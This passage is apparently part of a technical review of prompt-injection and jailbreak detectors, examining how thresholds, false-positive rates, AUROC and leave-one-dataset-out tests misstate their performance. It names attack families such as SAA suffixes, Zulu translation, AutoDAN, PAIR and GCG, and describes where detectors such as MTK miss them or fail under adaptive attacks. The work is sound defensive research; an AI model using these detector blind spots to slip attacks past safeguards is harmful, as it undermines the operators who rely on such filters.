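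Shire and Kim contrast these thresholds with the TF-IDF detector's threshold, which was 0.518 in all five runs. TF-IDF training produces the same detector whatever the seed, so the agreement between runs is not evidence that the threshold is stable. Drawing new validation samples would show how stable it is.

On PIDS-Bench itself, the unstable threshold has little effect on the FPR. DeBERTa flags an average of 32.8% of the hard benign prompts from public corpora at its tuned thresholds, and 31.4% at 0.5. In the run with published score counts, 63% of all hard benign prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so moving the threshold between those values changes the FPR by at most five percentage points. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.904 could give very different results on inputs that receive more intermediate scores. An operator who tunes for F1 also doesn't choose the FPR, but gets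 whatever rate the threshold with the best F1 produces.

### Ranking measures that disagree

Shire and Kim also compare the two fine-tuned detectors without choosing a threshold. One measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. DeBERTa scores 0.9985 and the other detector 0.9979. Like F1, this area depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which is about half here.

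The other measure is the partial AUROC, the area under the part of the ROC curve below a chosen FPR. Researchers usually rescale it so that a perfect detector scores 1. DistilBERT led on this measure below 10% FPR, by 0.937 to 0.850.

Shire and Kim's recall figures point the other way. At an FPR of 1% on ordinary benign inputs, DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks and DistilBERT 96.3%, and both catch more than 99% at 5%. Recall never falls as the FPR rises, so DeBERTa's curve stays above 98.4% from 1% to 5% and above 99% from 5% to 10%. Even if it caught nothing below 1%, the area would be at least

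0.04 × 0.984 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0889

out of a possible 0.1, or 0.889 after rescaling. Another common scaling, in which random scores get 0.5, would make the minimum 0.94. A partial AUROC of 0.850 therefore cannot describe the same curve as the recall figures. It may come from a different set of inputs, but the paper doesn't specify one. For an operator with a 1% limit on ordinary traffic, recall at that limit is the more useful number, and it favours DeBERTa.

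Neither ranking measure shows how many alarms would be false in practice. With 999 benign inputs per attack, DeBERTa's precision drops to 0.070 and DistilBERT's to 0.038. These figures assume that all benign traffic is as easy to classify as the ordinary test inputs.

### Training on hard benign prompts

If over-blocking comes from the training data, adding hard benign examples should reduce it. Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts and retrained the two fine-tuned detectors. The added prompts were written in a similar way to the 600 in the test but did not overlap with them.

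| Detector and hard benign source | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, written for the purpose | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, public corpora | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, written for the purpose | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public corpora | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The problem almost disappeared on prompts that resembled the new training examples but remained on the others. DistilBERT's fall from 46.1% to 39.0% could be due to variation between seeds. Adding 100 to 419 prompts made no consistent difference to results on public corpora. Shire and Kim did not try adding prompts from the public corpora to the training data, which might work better.

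This result casts doubt on an earlier reduction in over-blocking. Li and Liu tested their detector, InjecGuard, on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it flagged. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 benign sentences, each containing one, two or three of those tokens, and the researchers retrained the detector with them. Its FPR on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while recall rose slightly. They did not train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini wrote its sentences too, following much the same instructions, so the improvement may be smaller on prompts that people write.

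### How much a stress set shows about traffic

Shire and Kim describe their results as a measure of sensitivity. They accept that the 31% FPR on hard benign prompts does not predict the FPR in use, because nobody's traffic consists entirely of such prompts. They note that the effect on a real application depends on how often its users write them, which they do not estimate.

If a fraction h of benign traffic resembles the hard prompts from public corpora, the reported figures imply that DeBERTa's overall FPR at a threshold of 0.5 is roughly (1 − h) × 1.24% + h × 31.4%.

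| Hard prompts as a share of benign traffic | Overall FPR | Share of false alarms on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 20% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 57% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 86% |

If hard prompts make up 1% of a general chatbot's benign inputs, they hardly change the overall FPR, although the few users who write them still have almost a third of them blocked. At 5%, they more than double the FPR and halve the precision at 999 benign inputs per attack, from about 0.07 to 0.035. The share could easily be above 5% for a coding assistant or a security helpdesk. The objection therefore rules out using 31% as a forecast, but it also rules out 1.2% unless the application's users never write hard prompts.

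### Macro-F1 and recall at a fixed FPR

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026) picks each detector's threshold by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts, on a validation set of 149 prompts. Only 41 of these are benign, so each false alarm adds 2.4 percentage points to the measured FPR. The study then applies that threshold to three unfamiliar test sets and separately reports recall at its three fixed FPRs.

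For each test set, the table lists the detector with the highest macro-F1, followed by one that does better at 1% FPR. The "rules" are hand-written features for detecting attempts to override instructions or impersonate the system.

| Benign test prompts | Detector | Macro-F1 | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (384) | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
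| Alpaca (384) | RoBERTa with rules | 0.750 | 45.6% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| NotInject (339) | TF-IDF | 0.808 | 23.2% | 54.5% | 75.2% |
| NotInject (339) | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Qualifire (1,993) | Text embeddings with rules | 0.730 | 6.3% | 23.6% | 41.0% |
| Qualifire (1,993) | RoBERTa with rules | 0.637 | 11.8% | 30.5% | 47.6% |

On all three sets, the detector with the highest macro-F1 differs from the one with the highest recall at 1% FPR. The evidence for this is good on Alpaca and Qualifire, where recall at 1% FPR varied little between the three training splits. It is weak on NotInject, where DeBERTa's recall at 1% FPR had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the 1% limit allowed only three false alarms.

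On NotInject, adding simple indicators of override language to TF-IDF cut its recall at 1% FPR from 23.2% to 1.1%, presumably because the benign prompts contain the same language.

Macro-F1 uses a threshold from the validation data, while the recall figures use oracle thresholds from the test set. Neither measure gives the recall an operator would get by setting a 1% limit in advance.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* attributes the poor recall at low FPRs largely to badly calibrated scores and suggests temperature scaling, without testing it. Temperature scaling cannot improve this recall because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so every detector would keep the same ROC curve and the same recall at 1% FPR. Macro-F1 would also stay the same if the threshold were retuned on the validation data, because the new threshold would be the old one rescaled. Recall at 1%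 FPR can improve only if the detector ranks the inputs better, whereas macro-F1 could also improve if the threshold came from data closer to the test set.

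## A threshold set on one kind of benign traffic and used on another

A detector's realised FPR is the share of later benign inputs that it flags. This can be far from the intended rate if the calibration inputs differ in kind from the traffic the detector later screens, no matter how many calibration inputs there are.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the size of this error for jailbreak detectors that read signals inside the language model they protect. They ran four such detectors and a simpler baseline on four open chat models, against twelve families of jailbreak:

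- MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics) tracks which known prompts a new prompt resembles as the model processes it.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces in the model with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match a pattern typical of refusals.
- The linear probe is a logistic regression on the model's activations.
- The baseline is a perplexity filter, which reads only the text.

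MTK comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. The released version has a reference bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK sorts the bank by closeness to the new prompt, takes the k nearest benign prompts and averages their positions in the sorted list:

average position = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) × Σ m(j)

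Here m(j) is the number of malicious prompts closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If k is 3 and the three nearest benign prompts are the first, third and sixth nearest prompts overall, their average position is 3.3. If the three nearest prompts were all benign, the average would be 2. An outlier detector trained only on benign prompts then scores the sequence of averages across the layers.

Zhang and colleagues report that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and only 2% of hard benign ones. They took the hard prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals. MTK's released reference bank contains 200 OR-Bench prompts, so the 2% may be low partly because the bank includes examples from the same source.

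### From curated instructions to real prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for a 5% FPR. For each detector and model, they set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On Llama 2, MTK's FPR on other Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%. They then applied the same thresholds to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, using 500 from each of two collections, ToxicChat and WildChat. These are the realised FPRs on ToxicChat:

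| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many benign prompts as intended. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the target, although HiddenDetect on Llama 3 exceeded it by only one prompt in 500.

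With a calibration set of 200 prompts, the realised FPR can differ from its target by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that it would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases if the calibration and test prompts came from the same population. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above that level. The 20 rates are not independent evidence, because every threshold was set on Dolly and every detector was tested on the same prompts.

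As a more direct control for sample size, the researchers calibrated MTK on subsets of ToxicChat no larger than the Dolly sample and tested it on other ToxicChat prompts. If 200 prompts were too few, these thresholds should have failed about as badly as the Dolly thresholds. They gave a lower FPR, so the source of the calibration prompts matters here, not just their number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

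Part of the cause for MTK and the linear probe is that Dolly supplies 300 of the 800 benign prompts in MTK's reference bank, which was also used to train the probe. The calibration prompts were not in the bank, but they resembled prompts that were, so they got unusually low scores and produced a threshold that was too low for other benign traffic. This similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter has no reference bank and also exceeded its target on all four models.

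Mislabelled attacks among the "benign" prompts would also inflate the FPR, and WildChat's benign labels were assigned automatically. But MTK on Llama 2 flagged 20% of the WildChat prompts, so for its true FPR to be 5%, nearly one in six WildChat prompts would have to be an attack. Removing prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed the results very little.

### Recall after recalibration

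The remedy is to set the threshold on real prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, separate from the 500 used for testing. The table gives the results on Llama 2, with recall averaged over the twelve attack families.

| Detector | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 5.4% |
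| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 4.0% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 4.4% |
| Perplexity filter | 34.3% | 25.2% | 6.0% |

The FPR returned to about 5%, and MTK lost two fifths of its recall. Much of its earlier 96.5% recall had depended on flagging almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts. MTK was slightly ahead of the linear probe with thresholds from Dolly, but with thresholds from ToxicChat the probe caught many more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. The average gives each family equal weight, although the families range from 19 prompts to 500.

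Llama 2 is the fairest model for this comparison because the GradSafe results on the other three models come from the researchers' own port of the method. HiddenDetect is an adaptation on all four. GradSafe's 30.4% FPR on Mistral, for instance, may not hold for a version its developers had tuned.

### High AUROC with low recall

Averages over attack families hide large differences. The next table shows MTK's results for six of the twelve families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat for a 5% FPR.

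| Attack family | AUROC, Llama 2 | Recall, Llama 2 | AUROC, Mistral | Recall, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (fixed template with an optimised suffix) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu (request translated into Zulu) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.958 | 68.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.977 | 90.6% |
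| Jailbreaks collected from the web | 0.981 | 96.3% | 0.985 | 93.8% |

Every AUROC in the table is above 0.9, yet recall ranges from 3.4% to 100%. SAA on Llama 2, with an AUROC of 0.942, shows how this happens. Suppose every attack in a family got the same score and a share q of benign prompts scored higher. The AUROC would then be 1 − q, and any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would have an FPR of at least q. For an AUROC of 0.942, q is 5.8%, so a detector limited to a 5% FPR would miss the entire family.

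The real scores come close to this. At the calibrated threshold, MTK flagged 27 of the 500 benign prompts (5.4%) and caught 57 of the 500 SAA prompts. A slightly lower threshold flagged 38 benign prompts (7.6%) and caught all 500 SAA prompts. The other 443 attacks scored in a narrow range just below the calibrated threshold, along with only 11 benign prompts. If the attack and benign scores had followed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, recall at a 5.4% FPR would have been about 73%.

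In this range, each extra percentage point of FPR adds about 40 points of recall, which almost any operator would accept. But an operator who calibrates only on benign prompts cannot know that the cluster is there. The cluster is so close to the threshold that a threshold set on another sample of ToxicChat could have caught many more of these attacks. The failure is more stable on Llama 3, where MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts with an AUROC of 0.918.

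The released SAA prompts all make the same harmful request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so the cluster could be an artefact of the data. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts that put different requests into the SAA template, each with one of the released suffixes. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3, compared with 93.5% and 96.9% without the suffixes. MTK misses the prompts with suffixes because they have fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts do.

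These detection rates count attack prompts whether or not the attacks succeed. The researchers reused the suffixes without optimising them again for the new requests. They also checked 40 model responses that an automated judge had rated harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

### A 1% budget and a different reference bank

At a target FPR of 1%, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest mean recall of any detector that reads the model's internals, at 41.6%. MTK had a higher mean AUROC on the same model (0.962 against 0.938) and higher recall at the 5% target (74.2% against 68.3%), but its recall at the 1% target was only 17.4%. Anyone who used the AUROC or the 5% results to choose between the two for a filter that refuses flagged prompts would choose the wrong one.

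A second kind of detector can catch some of the attacks that MTK misses. The perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% target, because the suffixes are improbable text. MTK caught no SAA prompts on Llama 2, and flagging a prompt when either detector does would raise mean recall on that model from 12.5% to at least 20.8%. But the combined FPR could reach 2.0%, so an operator with a firm 1% limit would have to make both thresholds stricter.

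MTK's recall on a given family also depends on which prompts are in its reference bank. On Mistral, its recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers changed only the bank and recalibrated the threshold for each draw. The 100% in the table comes from the random seed in MTK's released configuration. The median across 50 seeds was 30.3%. By mean AUROC, the released seed ranked first of 50 runs on three models and second on Llama 2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen, but an operator who draws a new bank should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

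Adding examples of a missed attack to the bank can improve recall on that attack but reduce it on others. The researchers replaced 200 of the bank's malicious prompts with prompts in the SAA format and recalibrated. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA and cut the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who updates a detector to catch one missed attack therefore has to retest every family.

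All the attacks in these tests were already public, and none had been adapted to the detectors. Such adaptation can greatly reduce recall, which fell to nearly zero when Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against HiddenDetect. The failure of the Dolly thresholds does not depend on the attacks, because it concerns only benign prompts.

### Released classifiers on unfamiliar benign text

Detectors that classify text without using the protected model's internals have the same problem. *Confidently Wrong* set the thresholds of three released injection detectors to give a 1% FPR on 399 benign prompts, then applied the same thresholds to other benign inputs.

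| Benign inputs | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration prompts (399) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset (398) | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables (778) | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| NotInject (339) | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

No single correction would fix these thresholds. ProtectAI's detector kept its false-positive rate on the benign prompts from the jailbreak dataset but flagged 40% of the documents, while the smaller Prompt Guard 2 showed roughly the opposite pattern. An operator would need calibration data for each kind of input the detector screens.

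A threshold can also turn out too strict. *Confidently Wrong* tested a general language model as a fourth detector, scoring each input by the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the input contained an injection. On documents with instructions that hijacked the model's task, the detector's FPR fell to 0.1%, a tenth of the target, and it missed 80.5% of the attacks despite an AUROC of 0.909. The paper attributes this purely to a failure of calibration, since the scores still separate the classes. Lowering the threshold until the FPR reached 1% would catch at least as many attacks, but SAA shows that an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't guarantee catching many more.

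*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) found that a calibrated guardrail, which checks agents' replies rather than their inputs, both raised false alarms and missed real problems. It flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new task templates with new source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. For the model with the 7.8% rate, calibration had also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

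### SALLIE's 0.1% target

SALLIE, the detector of attacks in text and images, also exceeded its 0.1% limit on some of the test data, as Azov and colleagues had warned it might. The size of the error depended on the underlying model:

| Underlying model | FPR, text | Recall, text | FPR, images | Recall, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 6.0% | 76.8% | 0% | 70.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 65.7% | 10.7% | 100% |
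| SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 39.9% | 0% | 28.2% |

The recalls are hard to compare because detectors with the same intended FPR had actual FPRs ranging from 0% to 10.7%. Phi-3.5's perfect recall on images, for example, came with the highest FPR in the table.

The limit probably failed because 14,042 of the 14,292 benign validation texts were exam questions from a single benchmark, while the benign test texts were instructions from Dolly, hotel reviews and passages from a reading-comprehension dataset. The Gemma-3 version flagged 11% of the Dolly texts, 7% of the passages and none of the reviews. Dolly gave MTK a threshold that was too low, but here it was the unfamiliar source. How hard a curated dataset is depends on how it compares with the data used to build the detector and set its threshold.

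More tuning made SALLIE, one of the image detectors, worse at staying within its false-alarm limit. SALLIE finds the stored examples most similar to an input at several layers and uses the share that are malicious as its score. When Azov and colleagues tuned every setting for Phi-3.5 on images, they got a threshold of 0.06, so five or six malicious examples out of 88 were enough to flag an input. This version flagged 49 of 460 benign test images. When they kept settings shared with another model and tuned only the threshold, they got 0.682, and the detector flagged none of the 460 while still catching 97.5% of the attacks. Both versions had met the 0.1% limit on the validation images, but only 1,000 of those were benign, so the limit allowed a single false alarm.

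The same limit did not hold for PIShield, an injection detector that Azov and colleagues reproduced for comparison, which flagged every benign text in the test. They had fitted its classifier and set its threshold on the same validation data, so they chose the threshold using only inputs the classifier had already learned from.

### Attacks that change over ten months

A threshold that keeps its FPR can still lose recall as attackers change their methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 templates from a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten for each day, favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly. The pace of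 change in the data therefore depends partly on their model of how people pick a jailbreak.

They fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on the first month of data and compared three ways of running it afterwards. The first left the detector unchanged. The second retrained it every week on correct labels for all the new prompts, which would be too expensive in practice. The third, a cheap alternative, retrained it every week on labels from the previous week's detector.

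| Training | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% ± 2.0 | 95.8% ± 2.0 |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% ± 0.03 | 99.7% ± 0.03 |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |

At 1% FPR, the advantage of retraining is within the uncertainty of the unchanged detector's result. At 0.1% FPR, the advantage is clear, because the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained detectors missed 0.3%. The unchanged detector's recall at 0.1% FPR was 94.5% in the last month, down from 95.8%, but Piet and colleagues ran that comparison only once, so the drop could be noise. The rise in a fixed detector's miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months is better evidence of decay.

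These losses are small compared with MTK's after recalibration, and the benign prompts came from one source throughout. Because the FPR was held at 0.1% over the whole period, the results also don't show whether a threshold chosen in March would still have given 0.1% in December. This matters more when the detector is retrained, because each new version produces different scores and needs a new threshold.

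Retraining a detector on its own labels works only if the detector starts out accurate. With one week of correctly labelled data instead of a month, weekly retraining gave 97.5% recall at 1% FPR, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained. At 0.3% FPR, weekly retraining still raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3%, but monthly retraining gave almost none of that gain.

Retraining also depends on attacks changing gradually. The retrained detector caught only 12% of prompts made with GCG and 9% of those made with AutoDAN, two automated methods absent from the data. Retraining on its own labels could make this worse, since the detector would label the attacks it missed as benign and then train on those labels. For new methods, Piet and colleagues propose a slower check of what a suspicious prompt does. It replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and counts how many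 kinds of harmful answer a model then gives. The check caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN ones, at a threshold that flagged about 1% of benign prompts.

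## Detectors that learn to recognise the dataset: leave-one-dataset-out tests

Researchers often build a training set by merging public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only benign text. A classifier can then do well by recognising which dataset an input came from. Testing it on more inputs from the same datasets won't reveal this, because those inputs contain the same clues. Better calibration data can't fix the detector either, because it learned the wrong distinction in training.

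*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, collected about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them attacks, from 18 public datasets. The attacks include jailbreaks, indirect injections and attempts to extract a password from a chatbot, but also plainly harmful requests that use no trick, which injection detectors do not aim to catch. Most of the benign inputs are emails from the energy company Enron or prompts from collections of ordinary instructions. Fomin merged two password datasets that share a system prompt, leaving 17 datasets: six with only attacks, five with only benign inputs and six with both.

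The detector is a linear probe that reads a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin tested it in two ways:

- In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator shuffles all the inputs, divides them into five parts and trains five detectors, each on four parts, testing it on the fifth. Every dataset is in both the training and the test data.
- In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the evaluator trains one detector for each dataset, using all the other datasets, and tests it only on the one it has not seen.

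| Underlying model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama, the share of pairs in which the benign input scores higher than the attack rises 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracy on the same dataset with and without its training portion.

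| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so the gap between its two accuracies amounts to about three prompts.

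The Enron result shows that LODO measures more than whether a detector has learned to recognise datasets. Without Enron, most of the emails left in training are probably attacks, since they come from LLMail, a contest in injecting instructions into emails, and BIPIA, a set of emails, code and tables, 95% of which contain injections. Treating emails as suspicious is a reasonable thing for a detector to learn from that mixture. An operator who trains on all 17 datasets, including Enron, might see fewer false alarms on email than the LODO figure suggests. The LODO figure is the better guide for an operator whose traffic resembles none of the training sources.

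### Predicting the label from the source

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset an input came from. It was right 96.6% of the time when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features that people can interpret more easily. It was right 89.1% of the time when it used the raw activations. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

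The test comes from computer vision. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), Torralba and Efros introduced it in 2011 as "Name That Dataset" and found that models trained on one image dataset failed to generalise to others.

If a dataset contains only attacks, a detector can classify its inputs correctly just by recognising the dataset. Datasets with only one class supply 61% of Fomin's inputs. Given the datasets' sizes and class mixes, always guessing the more common class in an input's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Scoring each input by the share of attacks in its dataset would give an AUROC of about 0.97 without reading any of the text.

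That is higher than the probe's 0.912 on held-out datasets but lower than its 0.996 in cross-validation, so the probe must also have learned something that separates the classes within the mixed datasets. Some of what it learned there could also reflect sources, because the people who build a mixed dataset may take its attacks and its benign text from different places. Among the mixed datasets other than BIPIA, the gap in accuracy between cross-validation and LODO was still 12.5 points.

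### One-class datasets and pooled AUROC

Accuracy equals recall on an all-attack dataset and 1 − FPR on an all-benign one, so the held-out accuracies in the table measure different things. On Mosscap, the share of attacks missed rises from 0.5% to 20.6%, while on Enron the FPR rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

A dataset that contains only attacks or only benign inputs has no AUROC, because it has no pairs of an attack and a benign input to compare. Fomin therefore pools the held-out scores from all the datasets and computes one AUROC. Most of the pairs then compare an attack from one dataset with a benign input from another, and differences in format can determine which of the two scores higher.

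Suppose a detector gives a text a score of 0.9 if it begins with "Subject:" and 0.1 otherwise, and flags any text that scores above 0.5.

| Test inputs | Pooled AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emails with injections, 100 harmless questions | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| All of these, plus 100 harmless emails | 0.75 | 100% | 50% |
| All of these, plus 100 jailbreaks phrased as questions | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

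In the first row, the attack scores higher than the harmless input in all 10,000 pairs, so a detector that has learned nothing about attacks has a perfect AUROC. The harmless emails score the same as the injected ones and higher than the jailbreaks, which brings the AUROC down to that of random scores. Arp and colleagues describe the same problem in malware research, where combining benign apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app markets lets a classifier distinguish the markets instead of distinguishing malware from benign apps.

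Another problem with pooling under LODO is that it can understate the detector's performance. The pooled scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers, and a 0.6 from one may not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. Forman and Scholz show in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* that pooling lowers the AUROC when classifiers rank their own test inputs well but score them on different scales. In one of their examples, the scales of four classifiers differed so much that the pooled AUROC was only 0.80. The five classifiers in Fomin's cross-validation should be less affected, since they all train on nearly the same mixture.

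Holding out one class at a time can also bias the scores. Removing an all-attack dataset lowers the share of attacks in training, so the classifier tends to score the held-out attacks lower. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, measured this effect by shuffling the labels, which should give an AUROC of 0.5. The pooled AUROC averaged 0.41 in one task with unbalanced folds, and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones. Fomin weights the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this bias.

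Some of the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 may therefore come from mismatched scales, but not all of it can. The AUROC within each mixed dataset uses a single classifier and a single source, so mismatched scales cannot affect it, yet under LODO it ranges from 0.994 on SafeGuard down to 0.655 on BIPIA.

### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin also tried to identify the features responsible. If a feature has weight w in a detector trained on everything, and weight w(−i) after retraining without dataset i, its retention is

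r = the smallest value of w(−i) / w over all datasets i.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features are shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The share on Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of some kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose weight when that dataset is left out.

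Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector barely changed its mean AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensate, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The abstract of an earlier version of *When Benchmarks Lie* presented the shortcuts as part of the reason classifiers fail to generalise.

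Fomin tried deleting the information about datasets more thoroughly, by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Overall accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, whose attacks are in the responses of an agent's tools. Those directions apparently also carry information about attacks. Six other remedies, including several ways of reweighting the training data, changed the overall result by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

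Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security* that some probes rely on wording. They trained each probe on one attack dataset and one benign dataset, so source and class coincided completely. The probes were over 98% accurate on new inputs from the same two datasets, and a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

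They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each attack but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts from two of the datasets to remove the typical phrasing, the probes flagged at most 17%. Because this rewording changed the phrasing but kept the harmless meaning, it tests whether the phrasing causes the flags, which Fomin's feature weights cannot show.

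### How much to hold out

The same probes caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and up to 43% of those in AdvBench, when each dataset was held out of training. Fomin's probe, trained on many more sources, caught 42.8% in HarmBench and 90.8% in AdvBench. More varied training data probably helps, but a LODO test is also easier to pass when a similar dataset remains in training, as HarmBench did when AdvBench was held out. When Fomin held out both, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

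Holding out only attacks barely tests a detector for false alarms. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) leaves out one family of attacks at a time but splits the benign prompts at random, so the training and test sets share their benign sources. Its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms, but the FPR of zero applies only to benign prompts from familiar sources.

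Published headline figures can come from the easier test even when the evaluators also run a LODO test. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) evaluates a commercial detector on 16 public benchmarks with a single threshold. Its headline result, 95.4% recall at 1% FPR, comes from ordinary cross-validation. The detector flagged only 2.7% of NotInject, the set of harmless prompts with trigger words, but its training data in each fold included other NotInject prompts. The LODO results are F1 scores, which don't measure false alarms on an all-benign set such as NotInject.

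A good result on a new source does not rule out shortcuts, because the new source may contain the same ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give this warning in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, about software that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays but relied on confounding factors. Fomin likewise cautions that LODO understates the gap when datasets share a method of construction. About 10% of the inputs were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign, so some benign text treated as unseen had also appeared in the training data.

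### Comparing detectors at the same FPR

Fomin compared the Llama probe with three alternatives. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that its FPR on the five all-benign datasets matched the alternative's. The probe's figures are for held-out datasets.

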